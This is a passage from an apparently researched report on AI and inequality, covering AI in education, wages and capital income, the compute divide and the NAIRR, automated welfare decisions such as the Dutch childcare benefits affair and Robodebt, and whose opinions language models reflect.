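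Short trials could also miss gains that come late. In *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), lower-performing students using an AI learning platform improved, but later than stronger ones. A study that stopped early would have found only a widening gap.

The effects may be very different when pupils use AI on their own. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. After six months, users' homework scores were 18% higher, and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores in monthly exams, where they couldn't use AI, were 20% lower. About four in five users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably copying answers.

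High achievers' exam scores fell the most after they started using AI. If that is right, AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak pupils while leaving both worse off, and a government that tracked only the gap would mistake this for progress. The size of the loss is uncertain because pupils chose when to start using AI. Some may have started because they were losing interest in school, in which case their scores might have fallen anyway.

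### From productivity to income

Workers who become more productive don't necessarily earn more. Their employer could raise their pay, but it could also cut prices, keep the profit or hire fewer people. If a novice with AI can match someone with six months' experience, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. Wage gaps could then narrow because experienced workers earn less, without novices earning any more.

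Some workers could lose their jobs. If customer-support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer agents. A study that measures productivity only among the remaining agents would not count those who left. Workers in other countries may also lose out. Leigh warns that cheap AI expertise threatens countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines.

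So far the evidence on job losses is mixed. Leigh cites Stanford research that found hints of a hiring slowdown among young Americans in jobs where AI can do much of the work. Other research suggests that working from home may be the main cause, because it makes new employees harder to train. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in employment among young workers in such jobs. An Australian government report found that employment had mostly held up for people starting their careers. None of this rules out larger losses as AI takes on whole jobs.

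Even if everyone keeps their job and wages become more equal, total incomes can become less equal, because some people also earn money from what they own. When AI does a task that a worker used to do, part of the income from that task goes to the owners of capital, such as a company's shareholders. Leigh describes a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, so households that already own more gain more and can reinvest the proceeds.

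In an invented example, a lower-paid household has no savings, while a higher-paid one has $500,000 invested, which earns 5% a year before AI and 7% after it.

| | Lower-paid household | Higher-paid household | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before AI | $30,000 | $60,000 | 2.00 |
| Total income before AI | $30,000 | $85,000 | 2.83 |
| Wages after AI | $33,000 | $63,000 | 1.91 |
| Total income after AI | $33,000 | $98,000 | 2.97 |

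The lower-paid household's wages rise 10% and the richer household's rise 5%, so wages become more equal. Total income still becomes less equal because of the higher return on savings. The difference grows over time. If the richer household reinvests all its returns, its $500,000 in savings becomes about $1.3 million after 20 years at 5%, but $1.9 million at 7%.

It is unclear how much AI will raise returns. Leigh worries that if banks, shops and law firms all depend on a few AI companies, those companies could charge them like the owners of a toll road. Competition, particularly from open-weight models that any company can run, would limit what they could charge. Many middle-income workers also own shares through their pensions, which would spread some of the gains. But people with no savings would get none of these gains, and in the example, a rise in the return from 5% to 6.1% is enough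 to cancel out the effect of more equal wages.

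## Computing power for research and for building AI

Researchers call unequal access to computing power the compute divide. It limits who can build AI systems and who can check what companies claim about them. A ChatGPT subscriber can ask a model questions, but looking inside it, changing how it works or training a competing one takes chips and often the model's files, which far fewer people have.

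### What it costs to use, inspect, change and train a model

A language model contains parameters, the numbers it learns in training. For each token it processes, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also involves working backwards through the model to correct the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of text, this gives:

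operations to run the model ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*

operations to train the model ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

The first four rows of the table apply these formulas to a small model with 8 billion parameters. They assume that someone rents Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs) for $2.50 an hour and gets 40% of their top speed. The last row is a rough minimum for a frontier model.

| Task | Operations | H100 hours | Cost |
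|---|---|---|---|
| Using: one answer of 1,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Almost none | Far below one cent |
| Inspecting: recording the model's internal activity over 10 million tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 | $0.30 |
| Modifying: training it further on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $8 |
| Training it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens | 10²³ | 70,000 | $170,000 |
| Training a frontier model | 10²⁶ or more | 70 million or more | $170 million or more |

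Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training above 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, similar to the figure in the fourth row. All these costs are for a single run, but a project repeats its runs many times and also has to pay for data and salaries.

Inspecting or modifying a small model costs little, but the researcher needs its parameters, which developers of closed models don't release, and chips with enough memory to hold them. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on one 80-gigabyte H100. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so studying it requires at least 25 H100s. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) describes a shared American facility that lets scientists examine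 and alter models of that size.

### Who has the chips

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of academic AI researchers have no budget for cloud computing, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). With four H100 GPUs, training a small model from scratch would take two years, and training a frontier model would take about 2,000 years.

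Companies therefore build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies made 87, or 91.6%, up from nearly 90% in 2024. Universities made one alone and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95. Epoch AI, which compiles the list, selects models for reasons such as record performance or high citation rates. Companies' share of all models published online is presumably smaller.

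Outsiders can use many of these models but do little else with them. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95 models, was access through the developer's own servers. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code.

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15%, according to figures cited in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The first estimate describes clusters of chips and the second relies largely on customs records, so the difference between them doesn't show that the American share has fallen.

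National shares are also a poor measure of who can use the chips, because a student in Ohio has no more right to use Amazon's chips than a student in Nairobi. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Researchers at American universities can use shared public computers for free. From 2014 to 2023, about 71% of the users came from R1 universities, the official category for those that do the most research, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer count 146 R1 universities in their analysis of research spending, which is about 7% of the more than 2,000 institutions that the current sharing programme has served.

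The concentration of computing time at R1 universities is less unfair than it sounds, because these universities employ a large share of researchers. The average R1 user got only about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere, so most of the concentration comes from who uses the machines at all. Making the machines free has not changed who uses them very much.

Research money is becoming more concentrated. In one recent year, spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while it barely changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which well-funded universities can afford staff to write proposals, which helps them win the next grant. When the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, the first deadline was about six weeks away. A lecturer with a heavy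 teaching load and no grants office would have struggled to meet it.

### Do more GPUs lead to better research?

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. It also covers about 600 papers that were withdrawn or that one conference rejected. A language model extracted the number of GPUs from each paper, and 229 researchers answered a survey about their own projects.

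The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used many more. Papers that used more GPUs had slightly more citations. Citations were more strongly linked to total computing speed, which also depends on how modern the chips are.

Hao and colleagues conclude that more GPU power makes publication in top venues more likely, but their evidence is weak. Of the eight conferences they studied, only ICLR releases its rejected papers. Those papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

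Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's GPU capability by taking the largest set-up it reported and multiplying the number of GPUs by the top speed of each. The median rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four Nvidia A100s, the model before the H100.

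GPU capability was far more concentrated than citations. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most GPU capability had 84% to 90% of the total but only 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of the papers in that top fifth were among the most cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the others.

Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same conference and year, with similar teams. Having ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 5.8. Adding GPU capability to their statistical model increased the share of variation in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point. On a second measure of citation rank, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

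Computing power could still matter to an individual researcher, because citations vary so much for other reasons that even a useful advantage would explain little of the variation. In another of Chen and colleagues' models, ten times the computing capability was associated with 61% more citations, probably because a few papers with very large computing resources became extremely popular.

Both studies find a weak positive link between computing power and citations, although their titles suggest a larger disagreement. Both are also missing data for many papers. Only 16.5% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' collection gave a number of GPUs, and 46% of the researchers they asked reported using more than their paper stated. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 38.5% of papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. Papers that rely on a company's model over the internet may report no GPUs, even though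 the company used many.

A more serious problem is that both studies mainly compare published papers. Suppose 100 teams have many GPUs and 100 have few, and half of each group has a clever idea. A conference accepts any paper with a clever idea or a large experiment. A paper with a clever idea gets 20 citations, any other gets 10, and having many GPUs adds 5.

| | Papers accepted | Of which clever | Average citations |
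|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with many GPUs | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Teams with few GPUs | 50 | 50 | 20 |

In this invented example, GPUs double a team's chance of publishing and add citations to every paper, yet the published papers show no link between GPUs and citations. The teams with few GPUs that managed to publish all had clever ideas, which hides their disadvantage. People who never started a project because they had no GPUs don't appear in the data.

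Other biases work in the opposite direction, because well-equipped laboratories also have famous staff and wide networks, which attract citations whatever chips they use. When Chen and colleagues accounted for researchers' earlier citations and similar advantages, the estimate fell from 3.1 places to 2.7. Comparing papers on the same topic ignores any effect of GPUs on which topics people can study.

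Computing power may matter more for the most influential research. Bianchini and colleagues searched 27 fields for papers that introduced a term which later papers reused. After adjusting for differences such as researchers' affiliations and earlier citations, they estimated that the chance of introducing such a term was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, 7% to 8% for those that used one of them, and 16% for those that used both. They warn that better researchers may have adopted these tools earlier. In 2024, only about 1% of AI papers acknowledged using a supercomputer, so researchers evidently do a great deal of AI work without one.

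### From institutions to social class

None of these studies recorded researchers' family income or their parents' education. They compare institutions and countries, so they can't show how many AI researchers or company founders grew up poor.

Income and class probably affect access to computing power through who gets into a well-equipped institution. A student at a university with its own GPUs pays nothing to use them, while someone without that access may have to rent. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days. Renting four H100s for that long at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $30,000, which is more than a year's income for someone earning $25,000. Renting them for a quarter of that time would still cost more than $7,000.

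Allen and Taufer point out that regional and mainly undergraduate colleges introduce research to many students who would not otherwise consider it as a career. If these colleges can't support AI projects, those students may never try one. But there is little systematic data on these colleges, and an institution's equipment is only a rough guide to its students' class. The University of Texas at Austin and the University of California San Diego, for example, are public universities that run major supercomputing centres.

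### The National AI Research Resource

The main American attempt to share AI computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It began as a pilot in January 2024 and combines government supercomputers with chips, software and AI credits donated by companies. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, explain how a research team gets a share:

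1. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year. It describes the project and calculates the computing it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee that includes every provider matches successful projects to particular machines or services, and may change the amount.
4. The team hears back within three months, gets access one to three weeks later, and has 12 months to use its allocation. It must publish the results openly.

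The scheme is open to institutions of any size, and teachers can apply for their courses. But applicants must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, which rules out a self-taught programmer working alone. Reviewers also ask whether the team has computed at a similar scale, which favours people who already had access. A newer start-up option partly solves this by giving a team up to three months on one system to test its methods. Decisions on these applications take no more than two weeks.

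The pilot's first 35 projects included work on detecting deepfakes, AI safety and medical diagnosis, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Later projects included Iowa State University's image-reading models for farming and Carnegie Mellon's wildfire-tracking drones. Antypas reported that by April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. After two and a half years, it had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states.

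In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will build a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the providers. This should help colleges without technical staff, but the award is for running the service, and $7 million a year won't buy many chips.

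### How much public computing is enough?

The NAIRR government systems that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 H100s or closely related chips. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Even counting the older chips on the list, these systems have only about one ten-thousandth of that total.

If NAIRR users had all 1,360 GPUs to themselves, they would get about 12 million GPU hours a year. The pilot served roughly 360 teams a year, so each could have used almost four H100s full-time, about doubling what a typical academic has. In practice, teams get less because other researchers use the same machines and some awards went to courses. Donations add to the supply. For example, NSF announced a donation of a million H100 hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year.

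That is enough to inspect small models or train them further, which covers much of what academics do. A few teams a year could train a small model from scratch. Training a frontier model would occupy all 1,360 chips for nearly six years, and nobody else could use them during that time. NAIRR can therefore widen participation in AI research considerably, but it can't give the public an alternative to the companies' best models.

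Britain's AI Research Resource offers larger individual awards. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a starter route of up to 10,000 GPU hours within three months, enough to run four or five chips full-time. A second route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours over six months. If the chips were as fast as H100s, the largest award could train the small model in the table twice. Companies can apply as well as universities, so a start-up without rich backers could benefit. But neither route includes funding, so researchers still need another source for their salaries.

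Companies also give researchers free access. *After the Award* (2026) lists several such programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits for a company's model let researchers test its answers but not study its parameters. Amazon's research credits last 12 months, after which researchers have to compete for them again, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looked at African projects that test AI systems. One of those projects paid Amazon's normal prices.

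NAIRR itself depends on donors. In June 2025 Congress had still not fully authorised or funded it (*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, 2025). By January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause" as contributors.

Public systems also fall behind quickly. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a public supercomputer that nobody upgrades for two years loses about 90% of its share of the total. NSF is funding a much larger academic system in Texas and at partner sites, which will cost about $457 million in total. It made the award in July 2024 and expected the system to open in the 2027 fiscal year. According to Epoch AI, companies' spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about $457 million every four hours.

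## Automated decisions about poorer people

Someone who has never used a chatbot can still lose food benefits, a flat or a job interview because of an algorithmic decision system, which is software that makes or shapes decisions about people. A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer or switch to another service, but a benefit claimant can't choose a different fraud detector and may not know that there is one. Surveys of AI adoption don't count encounters with these systems. If they did, they would probably show that poorer people encounter AI more than richer people do.

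Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) was the first full account of this problem, and it describes three American systems. Indiana denied a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits in three years, because its new computer system treated any mistake on a form as a "failure to cooperate". In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranks tens of thousands of homeless people by vulnerability to decide who gets housing, because there are too few homes for everyone. A child welfare agency in Pittsburgh uses a statistical model to predict which children might suffer abuse or neglect.

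Eubanks calls such systems a "digital poorhouse". She argues that they deter poor people from claiming help, monitor those who do and punish those who break the rules, much as poorhouses did in the 19th century. Three cases can't show how common these effects are, but there are good reasons to expect poorer people to encounter more of these systems.

### Where poorer people meet these systems

Governments check the income and household of anyone who claims an income-tested benefit, often repeatedly. Rich people don't apply for these benefits, so they avoid the checks. Each time renters move, screening software combines their credit, eviction and criminal records into a score or recommendation for the landlord. Lenders score applicants of all classes, but people with savings can pay for a car repair without borrowing. Employers have most reason to use automatic filters for jobs that attract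 hundreds of similar applications. Shift-scheduling software predicts how busy a shop will be and sets staff hours to match, so a forecast of few customers can reduce a cashier's pay but not her salaried manager's.

TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* (2024) concludes that essentially all of the 92 million low-income Americans have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI. It defines low income as less than twice the federal poverty line.

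| Area | What software may help decide | Low-income people exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid (public health insurance) | Eligibility, home care, approval of treatment | 73 million |
| SNAP (food benefits) | Eligibility, suspected fraud | 42 million |
| Rented housing | Results of background checks | 39.8 million |
| Low-wage jobs | Hiring, monitoring, evaluation | At least 24.4 million |
| Full-time gig work | Pay | 8 million |
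| Unemployment insurance | Eligibility, identity, suspected fraud | 1.1 million |
| Child welfare | Risk of neglect | At least 72,000 |

These figures are rough estimates of how many people could be affected, and some are minimums. TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group, defines AI broadly enough to include older kinds of automation and counts some planned systems. Its figures also measure exposure rather than harm, since software may approve most of these people quickly and correctly. The group made no matching count of richer Americans, who also face automated checks on mortgages and medical claims, so the comparison by class depends mainly on who needs income-tested benefits and low-wage work. Better evidence of harm comes from two government schemes that official inquiries have examined in detail.

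### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. According to a summary from the University of Antwerp, the affair began around 2011 and 2012, when the press revealed benefit fraud that sometimes involved Bulgarian families. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, became much stricter. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs from official documents. It worked as follows:

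1. The authority compared past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect, and used them to weight several dozen risk factors.
2. The model added up each new applicant's points. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and people who weren't got higher scores.
3. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant and suspended payments.
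4. The civil servant, who couldn't see why the score was high, asked the parents for more evidence and could label them as fraudsters.

A high score meant only that an application resembled others that officials had judged wrong. A mistake such as a missing signature was enough for the authority to demand back everything a family had received. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep accusing people.

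The repayment rules were hardest on the poor. The scheme covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones. If each spent €8,000 a year and had to repay the whole benefit, the poorer family would owe €7,680 and the richer one €2,664. When parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments, so in this example only the richer family could spread its payments.

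One mother, a student with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000, according to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database. The ordeal lasted nine years. Other families lost their homes or jobs, and people with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds were especially likely to be affected.

Four government advisory councils warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble. The affair reached the wider public in 2018, and the algorithm's role emerged in 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

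Redress has been expensive and slow. The government had recognised 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house of parliament. Each gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. About a third of these victims, 14,805 parents, had failed a quick first check and were recognised only after the full assessment. Courts have ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

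By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had claimed further damages, according to a letter from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The government hopes to finish paying by the end of 2027. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they weren't entitled to. The minister responsible disputes this, because the records show that the authority sent letters but not whether parents answered. She has refused to reassess everyone, which would be slow and would frighten people who have already been wrongly investigated.

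### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on basic arithmetic and needed no machine learning. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government divided a person's annual income from tax records into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with the income the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to explain the difference. The government issued a debt to anyone who didn't provide enough information, and could deduct it from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

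A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200. While on the benefit, she correctly reports that she earns nothing.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
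| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging creates a debt of A$5,200 although she owes nothing. The method is accurate for people whose pay never changes, but they rarely need unemployment benefits. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Many also claimed for only part of a year.

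Through Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The average claim was about A$4,070. The judge also notes many documented deaths connected to the debts.

Before the scheme started, officials had reason to know it was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income to be used. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. Tribunals later rejected debts calculated by averaging in many cases, but the government kept issuing them.

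Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, as he recalls in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The scheme collapsed after one recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a test case to the Federal Court in 2019. A class action followed, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. The lawyers used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

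Most people whose money was wrongly taken can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which could pay much more but requires evidence. The last individual payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government plans to exempt the money from tax and income tests, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Otherwise, compensation for a false overpayment claim could have reduced people's benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) reported that only two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman.

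### A new search for benefit fraud

In April 2026, The Nation's *We All Hate AI* reported that the Trump administration had given the software company Palantir a no-bid contract for an AI system to look for fraud among SNAP recipients. The programme is so large that even a small error rate could lead to many wrongful accusations, though the contract itself isn't evidence of any.

Suppose that a share *f* of recipients commit fraud, and that a system flags a share *d* of them and a share *e* of honest recipients. Then:

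honest share of people flagged = (1 − *f*) × *e* / [(1 − *f*) × *e* + *f* × *d*]

If 1% of 42 million recipients commit fraud, and the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest people, it flags about 378,000 fraudsters and 832,000 honest recipients. More than two-thirds of the people flagged are honest. These rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever fraud is rare and the system makes some mistakes.

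The officials' next step then matters more than a slightly better model. If they check a case before changing anything, an honest recipient might only have to answer a letter. If they suspend payments first, as the Dutch did, hundreds of thousands of families could lose food money while they try to prove their innocence. In May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

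### Knowing that there is something to contest

Awareness of AI also differs by class. *Socioeconomic Disparities in AI Awareness* (Wang, Zhou and Liu, 2026) analysed a Pew survey of 10,087 American adults. People with more education or income were better at recognising AI in everyday products, felt more familiar with it and used it more. Feeling familiar with AI was a better predictor of recognising it than using it was, perhaps because people use products such as recommendation systems without noticing the AI in them.

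The survey dates from 2022, so its awareness levels are out of date. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% that year to 48% in February 2026. But the class difference hasn't disappeared. Gayman (2026), in *Nebraska Snapshot shows AI awareness differs by age, education, income*, reports that 47% of Nebraskans surveyed had heard a lot about AI, with larger differences between education and income groups.

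Ford and Ford also criticise Wang and colleagues' method because the question about AI use had no option for people who never use it, and the analysis treated ranked categories such as income bands as if they were exact quantities. They think the direction of the results may still be right.

Awareness matters because an appeal requires several steps. A rejected tenant has to suspect that a screening report played a part, get a copy, find the mistake and object in time. If 80% of people in one group manage each of these four steps, 41% complete all of them (0.8⁴). If 60% of people in another group manage each step, 13% complete all four, about a third of the first group's rate. Wang gives a similar example from hiring, where applicants who know that employers use AI screening can adapt their CVs, while others may miss out without realising it.

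Knowing about a decision isn't enough if nobody will explain it. Dutch parents knew the authority had accused them, but when they asked what was wrong with their applications, it often didn't answer. Even the civil servants didn't know what had produced the score.

### When both sides have AI

An advocate of a public token allowance argues in Tech Policy Press that AI will widen the imbalance between individuals and the landlords, insurers and companies they deal with. Large organisations can afford better models and staff who know how to use them, and they start with more lawyers. According to the article, legal representation in "removal proceedings" lowers the likelihood of removal by 35 percentage points. The phrase presumably means eviction here, since the passage is about tenants, though Americans also use it for deportation.

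The same article contains the best argument for the opposite view. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor, found that when law professors compared answers to complex legal questions, they preferred the AI's answers to those written by other professors 75% of the time. A tenant with no lawyer could gain a lot from advice of that quality. But the professors were judging answers to set questions, so the result doesn't show that tenants with chatbots win more cases. A tenant also has to know which facts matter, notice when a chatbot has invented a law, and speak at the hearing.

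Who gains depends on whether AI multiplies the advantages people already have or gives everyone the same help. In a simple model, the tenant's chance of winning is:

chance = *T* / (*T* + *L*)

Here *T* and *L* are the strength of the tenant's and landlord's cases as presented in court. Suppose they start at 1 and 4.

| Who has AI, and what it does | *T* | *L* | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
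| Nobody | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Only the landlord, doubling the strength of the case | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Both, doubling the strength of each case | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Both, adding 3 to each case | 4 | 7 | 36% |

The last row may be realistic for ordinary disputes, since less educated participants gained more from AI in the Argentine experiment. But AI also makes it cheaper to start a dispute. If landlords bring 100 cases without AI, 80 tenants lose. If both sides get AI and cheaper paperwork leads landlords to bring 150 cases, about 95 tenants lose, even though each has a better chance than before. Robodebt is an extreme example, because automation let the government make claims against hundreds of thousands of people without investigating each one.

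A chatbot is also much better at explaining a document than at finding out what an organisation has hidden. If today's chatbots had existed in 2017, one could have helped a Robodebt recipient compare payslips with the averaged figures and write an appeal, but it couldn't have told a Dutch parent which risk factors had raised her score. The same limit applies to a patient whose insurer won't explain a refusal, or a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects without a reason. None of these people can choose the software the organisation uses or the rules that govern it.

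### Are officials any fairer?

Defenders of automation reply that officials can be inconsistent and prejudiced too. The Dutch affair supports this. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". They selected these people by hand, without the risk model. A well-designed system could leave out nationality, apply the same test to everyone and keep a record that auditors can check. It could also approve straightforward claims immediately, which would especially help people who can't wait a month for money.

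But a system can be consistent and still be wrong. Robodebt applied the same arithmetic to people in very different circumstances, and Indiana's system treated small mistakes as refusals to cooperate. Eubanks would add that automation can't make a punitive policy fair. If a family loses its whole benefit over a missing signature, applying that rule equally to everyone only removes the chance that a lenient official will make an exception.

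The other difference is scale. As *AI Means 'Oh No' for Low-Income Americans* points out, a biased official can harm only the people whose cases he handles. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5% of 100,000 applicants. If a system usually wrongly refuses only 3%, that is 2,000 fewer people. But if a serious fault could make it wrongly refuse half of all applicants, the system is better on average only if the chance of such a fault is below about 4%. Trying it on 1,000 people first would probably reveal the fault before it affected the other 99,000.

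## Who has a say in how AI is built and regulated

Benefit claimants can't choose the software that assesses them. Most people also can't choose how a chatbot behaves or what the law requires of the company that makes it. Companies and governments decide these things, and they may listen mainly to people who already have good access to AI. Kevin Frazier, who wants the government to fund tokens for everyone, warns in Tech Policy Press of a "tokenocracy", in which the ability to govern oneself depends on the size of one's AI budget. The full argument has several steps:

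1. Companies build their products for the people who use them most and pay most.
2. Those people's conversations and ratings go into training, so models pick up their opinions.
3. People with money and knowledge of AI have more influence over the law.
4. These people want different things from people with little or no access.
5. So AI products and AI laws suit people with little access less well.

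Without the fourth step, the argument shows only that participation is unequal. If a cleaner and a software engineer want the same rules, the cleaner loses little in practice when lawmakers consult only the engineer, though she may still resent being left out.

### Customers and training data

The evidence for the first step is mostly circumstantial. An AI company earns as much from one Uber employee who reaches Uber's $1,500 monthly cap as from 75 people on a $20 plan. That gives it an obvious reason to improve coding agents rather than help with benefit forms. But free users matter too, particularly to a company that sells advertising, and OpenAI improved its free plan a great deal in 2026.

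The second step doesn't necessarily follow from the first, because the customers who spend most may supply the least data. Anthropic, for example, doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default. People who never use a chatbot supply no conversations, although a model may have learned from something they wrote on a forum.

### Whose opinions models match

Researchers can test the second step from the other end, by checking whose opinions the finished models share. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For each question, they calculated:

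match = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of possible answers, which are ordered from one extreme to the other. *W* is the smallest average number of places the group's answers would have to move to become the model's. Suppose half of a group choose the first of four answers and half choose the second, while the model always chooses the third. Half the group would have to move two places and half one place, so *W* is 1.5 and the match is 1 − 1.5/3, or 0.5. A group's overall score is the average across all questions.

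The table shows the scores of three OpenAI models. The first learned only from internet text. OpenAI trained the other two further, using feedback from people.

| Income | davinci (no feedback) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | 0.790 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| $50,000 to $75,000 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.702 |
| $75,000 to $100,000 | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
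| $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

All four models trained without human feedback matched the opinions of the poorest income group best, as did three of the five trained with it, including text-davinci-001. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that feedback shifted models towards wealthier people, but this happened in only the other two. Text-davinci-003 matched every income group less well than davinci did, and the drop was largest for the poorest group (0.109, against 0.069 for the richest).

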